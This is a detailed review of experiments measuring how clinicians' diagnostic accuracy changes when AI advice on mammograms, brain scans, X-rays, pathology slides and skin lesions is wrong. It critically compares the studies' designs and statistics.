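Reading a mammogram requires both seeing an abnormality and knowing what it means. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested only the second skill. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented cases, each with the imaging findings described in words and an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw one version of each case, and the researchers counterbalanced the versions so that right and wrong advice accompanied the same cases.

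The ten early-stage residents recommended the correct management, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases. Among the early-stage residents, accuracy fell most in the cancer cases, from 92% to 48%. In 19.4% of the wrong-advice cases where residents assigned the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the management to fit the wrong estimate.

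The wrong advice seems to have had almost no effect on the advanced residents, but the task may have made it easier to reject. The text gave them every finding they needed, and the wrong estimates were far from what those findings implied. A resident who knew how to manage a lump with the described features could ignore the percentage. In the mammogram experiment, experts had to be sure of what was in the image before they could reject the suggestion. The residents also completed an online form unsupervised, so some may have looked things up.

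### False alarms on brain scans

The X-ray experiment, the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists and the written breast cases included no measure of how participants performed without advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) measured this for nine radiologists looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls. The study used magnetic resonance scans that show blood flow in the brain and a commercial AI system that marks possible aneurysms. The AI's errors were real ones, which the researchers found by searching a radiology practice's records for scans on which the software had raised a false alarm. Ten of the 20 scans had at least one false alarm, and the other ten had only correct marks.

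Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Before starting, they saw five examples in which the AI had correctly marked an aneurysm. When using the AI, they had to look at its marks before the original images. They rated the arteries from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present).

| Radiologists | "Certainly not present" without AI | "Certainly not present" with a false alarm |
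|---|---|---|
| 3 inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| 3 moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| 3 very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The three groups were about equally sure that these arteries were normal when they read the scans alone, so the difference with the AI is hard to explain by the experts knowing more about these particular arteries. The change in ratings was statistically significant only for the inexperienced group. With AI, those readers also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for the false alarms, up from nine without it, while the very experienced readers recommended six, down from eight.

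But each group had only three readers, so one unusually impressionable resident could account for much of the difference. The 30 ratings in each row also aren't independent, because each reader supplied ten of them.

The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the AI. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though chance could explain the fall. Whether the higher sensitivity is worth the lower specificity depends on how common aneurysms are. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have one, and that an AI system has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. In 1,000 patients, this system would correctly flag about 18 and falsely flag about 162, so roughly nine in ten flagged patients would have no aneurysm. A reader who hesitates to dismiss false alarms would send many healthy people for further scans.

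Some participants doubted that expertise would protect patients even when the radiologist recognized the AI's error. Two said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they did not believe it was an aneurysm. One added that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear about such a finding and expect the radiologist to justify dismissing it. The experiment carried no legal risk, so it may have underestimated how often experts act on false alarms.

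### A system built to miss every aneurysm

In *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to miss aneurysms, an error that the study of false alarms did not test. They wanted a placebo for clinical trials of AI. The plan for one of those trials, *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, explains that the sham model should expose radiologists to the incidental effects of using AI without helping them find more aneurysms.

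Twenty-eight radiologists read scans from 300 patients, 50 of whom had aneurysms. The sham model missed all 50 and produced false alarms at a rate similar to a standard model's. Without AI, the radiologists correctly identified aneurysm patients in 823 of their 1,400 readings of those patients' scans. After seeing the sham model's output, they changed 44 of those right answers to wrong ones and corrected seven of their misses. They kept about 95% of their right answers, and their sensitivity fell by 2.6 percentage points. Shi and colleagues conclude that the sham model did not compromise performance, but the 95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.4 to 3.8 points, excludes zero, so the model did a small amount of harm.

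This result differs sharply from that of the earlier mammogram study, in which readers with CAD caught 21% of unmarked cancers and readers without it caught 46%. One possible reason is that the radiologists in the aneurysm study could see how unreliable the marks were. In each session, half of the scans came with output from the standard model and half from the sham, so an attentive reader would have found many aneurysms that the software had left unmarked. The mammogram readers had previously used software that seldom left a cancer unmarked. Radiologists may also find it easier to keep a diagnosis when they can see the aneurysm and the only evidence against it is a missing mark.

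### Three meanings of "expertise protects"

The claim that expertise protects clinicians from wrong advice could mean that experts are more accurate overall, that their accuracy falls less when the advice is wrong, or that they reject more of the wrong advice. The experimental results differ for these three meanings.

| Experiment | More accurate overall? | Smaller fall in accuracy? | More wrong advice rejected? |
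|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues: radiologists and other physicians | Yes, about 80% and 66% | No, 40 and 38 points | Yes, 50% and 38% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced and inexperienced | Yes, about 71% and 62% on the last 40 cases | Yes, 37 and 60 points | Probably, as 45.5% and 19.8% were correct despite wrong suggestions |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, management: advanced and early-stage residents | Yes, 90% and 61% | Yes, 1 and 32 points | Yes, 89% and 45% |
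| Kim and colleagues: very experienced and inexperienced | Mixed, with higher specificity but slightly lower sensitivity | Yes, no net change in confident dismissals, compared with a 40-point fall | Yes, 63% and 23% dismissed with certainty |

In each row, the experts' figure comes first. The overall mammogram figure assumes that the accuracy reported for cases with correct suggestions applies to the 28 such cases among the last 40. Accepting all 40 suggestions would have scored 70%, so the very experienced radiologists did about as well as the fake system, and the beginners did worse.

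Higher overall accuracy is the least informative of the three, because experts could be more accurate than beginners even if they followed every wrong suggestion they could not immediately refute. A smaller fall in accuracy is closer to what people usually mean by protection, but in three of the four experiments the fall includes the benefit of right advice. If beginners gain more than experts from right advice, their accuracy has further to fall when the advice is wrong.

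The rejection rate comes closest to measuring what a hospital needs from a human reviewer, and experts had the better rate in all four experiments. They may reject more wrong advice because they more often know the right answer, not because they are less easily swayed. The reason matters little to the current patient, but it matters for predicting what will happen with harder cases, where an expert might be as uncertain as a beginner is with ordinary ones. Only the aneurysm experiment compared groups that had been about equally confident without AI, and it had nine participants.

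The word "expert" also covers a wide range. In the X-ray experiment, about two-thirds of the radiologists were under 35, and radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate. An advanced resident in the experiment with written cases would probably have counted as inexperienced or moderately experienced in the mammogram study.

### Anchoring and the search for confirmation

Gaube and colleagues suggest that physicians accepted wrong advice because of anchoring and confirmation bias. Anchoring is the tendency for a first suggestion to pull later judgments towards it. Confirmation bias then leads physicians to look for features that fit the suggested diagnosis and pay less attention to everything else. The researchers note that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice. An AI result already on the screen could lead them to check one diagnosis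 instead of examining the whole image.

The results for individual X-rays are consistent with this. Wrong advice was particularly harmful in two cases that depended on known blind spots. A physician who checks the suggested diagnosis and finds something that resembles it has little reason to look in a blind spot, such as the area behind the heart. But physicians might have found these cases hard even without advice, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

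The radiologists thought less of the advice labelled as AI but were no better at resisting it, which also fits anchoring. Physicians who deliberately defer to advice should do so less when they trust its source less, but a suggestion should act as an anchor wherever it comes from.

Other findings look more like deference. Physicians in the X-ray experiment were less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong, so some may have had doubts and agreed with the advice anyway. Among the residents who read written cases, median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 4 to 2 out of 5 when it was wrong, but those at an early stage still often followed it. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees may hand over responsibility for the decision and use the estimate for reassurance.

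The brain scans suggest that the AI may have exposed gaps in beginners' knowledge, rather than causing anchoring or deference. Most of the increases in suspicion concerned arteries that the reader had confidently called normal without AI. The false alarms often marked harmless loops in blood vessels, which can resemble aneurysms. A beginner reading alone might not have noticed the loop, and the mark would then have drawn their attention to something they did not know how to interpret.

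None of these experiments recorded where participants looked or which diagnoses they considered, so they cannot show how often each explanation applies. Which explanation is more common affects which safeguards are worth trying. Having clinicians record a first opinion before they see the advice might reduce anchoring, but it would do less for a radiologist who rates the system at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2.

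## What image readers do when a real AI system is wrong

Researchers have also tested image readers with real errors from working AI systems, as Kim and colleagues did with false alarms on brain scans. To get enough errors, they can include far more in the test than the system would normally make.

The experiment would be impractical without this selection. Suppose 8 women in 1,000 have breast cancer and the AI misses one cancer in ten. It would then miss one cancer for every 1,250 women screened, so a reader would have to examine about 17,500 mammograms to see 14 missed cancers.

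Readers may respond to the unusually high number of errors in a test. RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) describes an experiment in which 20 thoracic radiologists and 10 residents read 120 chest X-rays, first without AI and then with either a more accurate or a less accurate system. They changed their answers more often with the more accurate system. If readers discount a system that often fails, a test with many errors could underestimate the harm from a rare error by a system they trust.

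### Ten breast-screening readers and 28 AI errors

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service. Their median experience was 14 years. Each read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial system from Lunit. The system scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100, and it marked those scoring 10 or more. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

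| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40 women with cancer | 26 cancers found | 14 cancers missed |
| 20 women without cancer | 6 correctly cleared | 14 false alarms |

The AI was therefore right on only 32 of the 60 cases, or 53%. On the 14 cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. Most readers could see these cancers without AI, so difficult images alone do not explain the low score with it. The 2004 mammogram experiment found a similar pattern for cancers with no marks, though it compared two different groups of readers.

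Scores also seem to have fallen for all ten readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for the fall. The researchers used a test that compares each reader's two scores. With ten readers, 0.002 is the lowest p-value the exact version of that test can produce, and it occurs only when all ten scores change in the same direction.

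### False alarms that made readers more accurate

The readers did better with the AI on the 14 healthy women for whom it had raised a false alarm. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, or from three correct dismissals to five or six. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), an editorial published with the study, contrasted the readers' good judgment about false alarms with their automation bias when the AI missed a cancer.

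The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because wrong advice can only do damage where the reader would otherwise be right. Without AI, the typical reader was right about ten of the cancers the AI missed but only three of its false alarms. The false-alarm mammograms came from healthy women but evidently looked suspicious to people too. In the brain-scan experiment, radiologists working without AI were confident that most of the falsely marked arteries were normal, and the false alarms did mislead the beginners.

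It is still odd that accuracy rose when the AI marked something harmless, possibly because many of the marks had low scores. AuntMinnie reproduces a normal mammogram on which the AI had marked three regions, two with scores of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when they read the images without the AI, and two did when they saw the marks. The researchers counted the marks as a false alarm, but a reader who was already worried about a region may have taken a score of 35 as reassurance.

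The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would explain why sensitivity fell and specificity rose. Because all ten read without AI first, the study cannot separate the AI's effect from this change or from anything else that differed between the rounds. Memory of the images is a smaller worry after six weeks, and it would more likely have helped readers find the cancers again than made them miss them. Having half the readers start with the AI would have balanced out these influences.

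AuntMinnie reports that the researchers want developers to set their systems to miss fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss the false alarms. Systems usually do this by marking more regions, but the researchers also warn against adding marks. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. To miss fewer cancers without adding marks, a system has to get better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

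Some evidence suggests that readers can reject an AI's false alarms. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI or a person gave the first opinion on each mammogram, and a second reader then reviewed it. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. But the AI matched human sensitivity and had lower specificity, so false alarms probably made up a larger share of its errors than of the human readers'. Second readers may have found false alarms easier to overturn than missed cancers, whether the AI or a person made the error.

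### What the readers' eyes did

On the cancers that the AI had missed, Taib and colleagues recorded 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without (p = 0.03). On the false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without (p < 0.01). The researchers, quoted by Hall, interpret this to mean that readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area, and so left cancers undetected, and that they reviewed the false marks more superficially.

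These differences are very small. Over half a minute, 0.03 fixations per second is about one fixation, yet sensitivity fell by 32 points. Losing one fixation could matter a great deal if it would have landed on the cancer, but an average over the whole reading does not show where fixations were lost. These figures therefore do not show whether CAD-style marks make readers overlook cancers or misjudge them.

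The direction of cause is also uncertain. Readers tend to stop and examine what they suspect is a cancer. If they had decided that a faint shadow was harmless because the AI didn't mark it, they would pause less often, and the eye-tracker would record the same drop as if they had searched carelessly.

Fixations changed only when the AI was wrong. Readers could not know in advance which outputs were wrong, so if they searched less simply because the AI flagged nothing, they should also have searched less on the mammograms of healthy women whom the AI correctly cleared. The study had only six such women, too few to rule out that readers did search less, and the researchers list the small number as a limitation. They also note that they tested only one company's product and that the readers were experienced with mammograms but had little experience using AI.

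Image readers can search less and still perform better. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports an eye-tracking experiment with mammograms that were not selected for AI errors. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. The same habit would make them more likely to miss a cancer in an area the AI left unmarked. It may also depend on the task or the display. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small study of chest X-rays, readers took longer with computer marks and their gaze changed in a different way.

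### An AI set for ordinary screening, used on a list full of cancers

An earlier experiment in Sweden also found lower sensitivity and higher specificity. It used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of the scan. Three breast radiologists did the whole screening procedure, with two independent readings of each case and a discussion of any case that either reader had flagged. They did this without AI and then, six weeks later, with another version of Lunit's software.

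This time the software also gave each woman an overall result, which was positive if her highest score was at least 40. The researchers had chosen that threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. By this standard, the example with scores of 35, 35 and 10 would have been a correct negative rather than a false alarm.

| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
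|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

Working without AI, the study radiologists recalled far more women than the original screeners had. Nobody had told them how common cancer was in the set, but they probably noticed that it was common and lowered their threshold for recall. Research on visual search is consistent with this explanation. Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that readers miss more disease as it becomes rarer.

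With the AI, the readers missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Nearly all of the changed assessments went from positive to negative. The first readers changed 66 in that direction and two in the other, and the second reader changed 102 in that direction and four in the other.

Most of these changes concerned women whom the radiologists had flagged despite rating them "probably benign". Of 161 such women whose results they switched to negative, 107 were healthy and 54 had cancer. The radiologists were more likely to drop a correct suspicion when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than when they had seen calcium deposits or several signs together.

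The researchers distinguish two things that people call automation bias. In one, the AI shifts the reader's threshold for recall, which makes one type of error more common and the other less common. In the other, the reader copies the AI's mistakes and makes more errors of both types. Their own results and those of Taib and colleagues fit a shift in threshold. The results of Dratsch and colleagues, who used suggestions invented for the experiment, look more like copying.

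A shift in threshold can be useful, for example by making strict and lenient readers more alike. In Sweden, a threshold chosen for ordinary screening was too strict for a list on which half the women had cancer. A hospital could create a milder version of this mismatch by using AI to sort high-risk women into a separate list and then showing radiologists the usual verdicts. However, these figures can't be used to predict the effect on ordinary screening, because radiologists there already have a specificity of about 98%, which would leave the AI little to correct. The fixed order of the two sessions is a weakness here too.

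### Students and qualified radiographers with a poor system

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used an AI system that had performed well in the laboratory but poorly on images from a hospital in Australia. The AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations chosen at random, so the researchers did not need to add more errors to the test. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Radiographers take X-rays, and in Britain some also report on them.

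Each participant received three examinations of the arm or hand. They judged each image first on its own and then with a heat map. Finally, they saw the AI's verdict on the whole examination and its confidence as a percentage.

| Participants | AI right: before and after | AI wrong: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3%, then 57.3% | 59.0%, then 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5%, then 65.2% | 68.6%, then 64.3% |

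Wrong AI output lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Students reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's output 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the radiographers. Both groups were still more accurate overall with the AI, although it was right only slightly more than half the time.

The difference between the groups is weakly supported. The final scores for wrong AI output rest on 53 decisions by students and 39 by qualified radiographers, and the researchers averaged percentages across examinations. If the decisions are pooled instead, scores fall by about 6 percentage points for students and 4 for qualified radiographers. The first scores are also for single images, while the final ones are for whole examinations, so some of the change may come from having seen all the images. Many participants used a mobile phone, which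 may help explain why accuracy was little better than chance before participants saw any AI output.

Before any AI feedback, participants did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right (62% compared with 49%). Difficulty therefore cannot explain the drop, although a common worry about using a real system's failures is that people also find those cases harder.

Exposure to the errors lowered participants' average trust in AI by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5, in both groups. With only three examinations each, participants had little chance to learn which kinds of output to distrust.

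### Liver cancers read in a balanced order

Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, avoided the problem of a fixed order. Eleven pathologists read 80 digital slides of liver tumours and decided whether each showed hepatocellular carcinoma or cholangiocarcinoma. The distinction matters because doctors often treat the first with a liver transplant, which is usually unsuitable for the second. Each pathologist read every slide twice, at least two weeks apart, once with the AI and once without. In each session, pathologists read half the slides with the AI and half without, and which half they started with was random.

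The AI was right about 84% of the time. The pathologists' overall accuracy was 89.8% without it and 91.4% with it, a difference that chance could explain. That average combined two large, opposite effects. When the AI was right, using it multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3. When it was wrong, using it cut the odds to about a quarter of what the same pathologists achieved on the same slides without it (odds ratio 0.253, 95% confidence interval 0.126 to 0.507).

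Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A pathologist who would get 80% of such slides right working alone has odds of 4 to 1. A quarter of that is about 1 to 1, or 50% of slides right. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of about 34% to 67%.

The researchers suggest that the pathologists relied on the AI more when the tumour was hard to classify. On the hardest grade of tumour, accuracy was 76% without AI and 31% when the AI was wrong, a gap of 45 points. On the easier grades it was 92% and 65%, a gap of 26 points. However, the odds of a correct answer fell by almost the same proportion, to about a seventh of the unaided level on the hardest grade and a sixth on the easier grades. These figures also compare the slides that the AI got wrong with all slides of the same grade, so some of each gap may reflect harder slides, a problem that the odds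 ratio of 0.253 avoids.

Pathologists chose which part of the slide to send to the AI, so some of its wrong answers were partly due to their poor choices. A pathologist who had misunderstood a slide might select an unrepresentative patch and then get an answer that confirmed the mistake.

The harm appeared at every level of experience, including among three specialists in digestive diseases who routinely diagnosed these cancers. But Kiani and colleagues had only two or three pathologists at each level, and the AI was wrong on about 13 slides per person, so they could not show whether specialists were as vulnerable as trainees.

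### Whether experience predicts the effect

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger data set, covering 140 radiologists and 324 patients with chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 possible findings, such as an enlarged heart, with or without the AI's own estimate. The researchers counted AI as helpful when it brought a radiologist's estimate closer to a reference probability.

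AI estimates less than 20 points off reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. Those more than 80 points off increased it by 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 24.3), which is more than most radiologists' average error without AI. The harm grew steadily between these extremes, although the pattern varied between findings.

Years of practice, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict how much a radiologist gained or lost from AI output, either separately or combined. The researchers tested whether experience predicted the average effect of all AI output, most of which was accurate, so their result is compatible with the experiments in which wrong advice harmed beginners more. Suppose a beginner gains 10 points from right advice and loses 30 from wrong advice, while an expert gains 2 and loses 6. If the AI is right three times in four,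 the average effect is zero for both, even though wrong advice does the beginner five times as much harm.

A radiologist's skill without AI was no better a predictor of how much AI helped. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on separate cases, the relationship between them was not statistically significant. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain more from AI when the researchers used the same cases for both measurements, but a radiologist who does badly on a set of cases partly through bad luck will probably do better on them the next time, with or without help.

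The direction of the AI's errors had the opposite effect to the one in the mammogram study. Estimates that were 20 to 40 points too high increased the radiologists' error by about 3 points, while estimates that were too low by the same amount reduced it by nearly 3. A wrong estimate can help if it offsets the reader's own mistake. If the reference probability is 40 and a radiologist would say 70, an AI estimate of 10 might bring the answer down to 50, which is closer to the reference. An estimate that is somewhat low is also a much milder error than failing to mark a cancer. Yu and colleagues warn against using these patterns to draw conclusions about how radiologists think, because the AI's errors were not assigned at random and may be correlated with other features of the case.

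Nothing the researchers measured identified which radiologists AI would harm, so they suggest testing each radiologist's response to AI directly, on cases like those in the hospital where the system will be used. Such a test would need many cases where the AI is wrong, and even this data set contains only 371 estimates on findings where the AI was more than 80 points off, fewer than three per radiologist.

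## Wrong advice after a first diagnosis of a skin lesion

In most experiments on skin lesions, clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies. In nine of them, each reader diagnosed the same case first without AI and then with it.

### What the first answer reveals

Clinicians whose final answer matches wrong advice may have been wrong without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the final diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the diagnosis made without AI was wrong too, so only 12 changed from right to wrong. But at most 39 of the 120 diagnoses made without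 AI were right, so 12 is still a large share.

Recording a clinician's first diagnosis also lets researchers identify cases where the AI repeats the clinician's mistake. This does not lower accuracy, but it can make the clinician more confident. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) asked 12 German dermatologists to each classify 100 images as melanoma or a harmless mole. The dermatologists later reassessed the same images with their earlier answer and a real AI's answer on the screen. When the AI had made the same mistake as the dermatologist, the dermatologists' average confidence rose from 62% to 70%, though each had only about seven such images.

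Clinicians also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI. In the melanoma experiment reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), at least two weeks separated the readings. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) counts the changes made by 109 of the clinicians. Clinicians who were right at first switched to the wrong answer in 58 of 853 cases (7%) when the AI was also right, and in 64 of 146 cases (44%) when the AI was wrong. Most of that 44% seems to be due to the AI. Dermatologists in Maron's experiment could see their earlier answers, and they almost never changed one that the AI agreed with.

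### Seven diagnoses and four kinds of support

The skin-cancer experiment by Tschandl and colleagues had 302 participants from 41 countries. Just over half were qualified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. Each online test had 28 images, four of each of seven lesion types. Three types counted as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a group of actinic keratoses and very early carcinomas. The other four were moles, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas (harmless skin nodules) and vascular lesions. Participants diagnosed each image first without help and then with one of four kinds of support.

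| Support | What participants saw | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI multiclass probabilities | A percentage for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| AI malignancy probability | One percentage | No improvement |
| AI image search | Similar images with known diagnoses | No improvement |
| Crowd probabilities | How often 511 earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis | Improved |

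A single malignancy percentage is little help in choosing among seven diagnoses. Participants took an average of 16.5 seconds to use the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds for the AI's multiclass probabilities, and they increasingly ignored the images.

The gain from the multiclass probabilities was 13.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 15.2). But the neural network alone averaged 77.7% across the seven lesion types, so participants would have done about as well by always copying its top diagnosis.

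### Giving the highest probability to a wrong diagnosis

Tschandl and colleagues then recruited 155 participants for a test of faulty AI, using only the multiclass probabilities. Participants again answered before and after seeing the probabilities. In each session, the researchers left the probabilities unaltered for some images, and for others they swapped the probability of the right diagnosis with that of a random wrong one. For example, if the network gave melanoma 80% and a vascular lesion 1%, the participant might see 1% for melanoma and 80% for a vascular lesion.

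Compared with diagnosing without AI, the median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points when the AI's probabilities were unaltered and fell by 6.3 points when they were switched. The switched probabilities lowered accuracy in all five experience groups, from people with less than a year of dermatoscopy (examining skin with a lighted magnifier) to those with more than ten years, though the most experienced group had only 14 members.

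If these participants were initially about as accurate as those in the main experiment, a 6.3-point loss means they gave up roughly one in ten of their right answers.

Random errors may be cruder than a network's own errors, and so easier to reject. But the switch gave the wrong diagnosis the high probability that the network had assigned to the right one, whereas real errors tend to come with lower confidence. In the experiment by Maron and colleagues, the AI's average stated confidence was 72% when it was right and 35% when it was wrong.

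### Who changed their answers

Tschandl and colleagues' main experiment used the network's unaltered output, which was mostly right. The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, while those with more than ten years' experience changed 14.7%. The less experienced also tended to gain more from the AI, although the correlation was weak (r = −0.18).

The researchers inferred participants' confidence from their speed rather than asking them about it. They counted an answer as confident if it was faster than that person's average, although a quick answer could also be careless. By this measure, participants overall changed 14.7% of their confident answers and 37.5% of the others. When the AI contradicted the most experienced participants, they switched 29.8% of the time if they were confident and 53.9% if they were not. The least experienced tended to accept the AI's contradictory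 diagnosis even when they were confident.

With the AI's help, the most experienced participants had a net gain of 13.4 points on their unconfident answers and essentially none on their confident ones. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it. This might also protect them from wrong advice, but the researchers did not analyse participants' confidence in the test where the AI gave faulty advice.

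Participants also switched more often when the AI gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than it gave theirs. When they kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's top one, the AI had usually ranked it second or third. A display that gives 80% to a random diagnosis and 1% to the right one therefore has unusually persuasive numbers.

Clinicians may also accept errors in one direction more readily than in the other. Participants who saw only a malignancy probability tended to switch between benign and malignant at a threshold below 25%, not at 50%. In Maron's experiment, 72% of all changes were from benign to malignant. Real systems may err in the same direction. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* reports that an AI's specific diagnosis matched the laboratory diagnosis in only 28.6% of cases, possibly because the system names a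 cancer even when a harmless mole is more likely, in order to miss fewer cancers. Switching the AI's advice at random does not reproduce this pattern.

### Confidence as a guard

Confidence can protect clinicians from wrong advice only if they are more confident when they are right. In Maron's experiment, when dermatologists disagreed with the AI, their initial confidence was barely higher if they were right (63% on average) than if the AI was right (61%).

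The AI's confidence was a much better guide to whether the AI was right. In those disagreements, it averaged 33% when the AI was wrong and 65% when the AI was right. The dermatologists made some use of this, since the AI's average confidence was 63% when they switched and 54% when they did not. Even so, they gave up a right answer in 39% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and corrected a mistake in only 46% of the cases where it was right. Relying more on the AI's confidence might have helped them, but that would have failed in Tschandl's test of a faulty AI, where the switched probabilities made wrong answers look as certain as right ones.

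A different kind of confidence, in one's knowledge of the subject, may offer some protection. Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, gave 50 general practitioners ten skin lesions with short patient histories. The practitioners answered before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI, which misdiagnosed two of the lesions, one benign and one malignant. For these two, correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22% and correct management plans from 54% to 25%, even though the practitioners knew that no real AI was involved. Those who resisted the wrong advice were more confident in dermatology and more likely to use a dermatoscope regularly. However, the researchers classed only five practitioners (10%) as resistant for diagnosis, judging each on two lesions.

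Clinicians' confidence after seeing the advice is harder to interpret, because the advice may have produced it. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that experience and belief in one's own ability were associated with less reliance on the AI, but higher confidence during AI-assisted decisions was associated with more reliance.

Clinicians who are accurate without AI can also be misled. In the data that Wies and colleagues analysed, when the AI was wrong, the 15 clinicians with the highest unaided accuracy gave up 12 of 26 correct first diagnoses, while the 20 with the lowest gave up 6 of 24. These counts are too small to show that the most accurate clinicians were more vulnerable, and some clinicians may have been in the top group partly through luck.

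### Small losses across skin tones

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) found much less harm from wrong advice. The experiment included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians and used 364 images of 46 diseases, mostly inflammatory ones such as eczema. Participants typed as many as three diagnoses in order of likelihood. If the AI's suggestion was not on their list, they could ignore it, add it or make it their leading diagnosis.

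Some participants saw suggestions from a real system that was right 47% of the time, while others saw an artificially improved version that was right 84% of the time. With the real system, the share of leading diagnoses that were correct on the eight main diseases rose from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care physicians.

When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of leading diagnoses fell by 1.2 percentage points in both groups, which could be due to chance. Participants replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. When all three of their own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time and primary-care physicians 14%. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another does not lower accuracy, but it could still send a patient for the wrong treatment.

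These results conflict with Tschandl's less than they seem to. Groh's participants had to name a disease from one photograph without a list of options, which is hard, so they had few right answers to lose. If their unaided accuracy on these images was about average, a 1.2-point fall means that dermatologists lost about 4% of their right answers and primary-care physicians about 9%, compared with an estimated 10% for Tschandl's participants. Groh's reported p-values are also compatible with a larger fall, of up to about 5 points for dermatologists.

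Other features of the experiment may have made wrong suggestions easier to resist. The instructions warned that the AI was not perfectly accurate, and participants learned the correct diagnosis after every image, so they could see how often it failed. They saw its suggestions without probabilities. When the real system classed an image only as "other", the software suggested a less common disease at random, which doctors could often have dismissed at once. Participants could also add a doubtful suggestion to the list without giving up their first choice.

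The button layout also affected participants' choices. Moving the button for replacing the leading diagnosis from the top of the list to the bottom made them choose it 9 percentage points less often.

Without AI, physicians were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Although the real system was about equally accurate on both, it widened the gap for primary-care physicians by 5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that these physicians may know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin.

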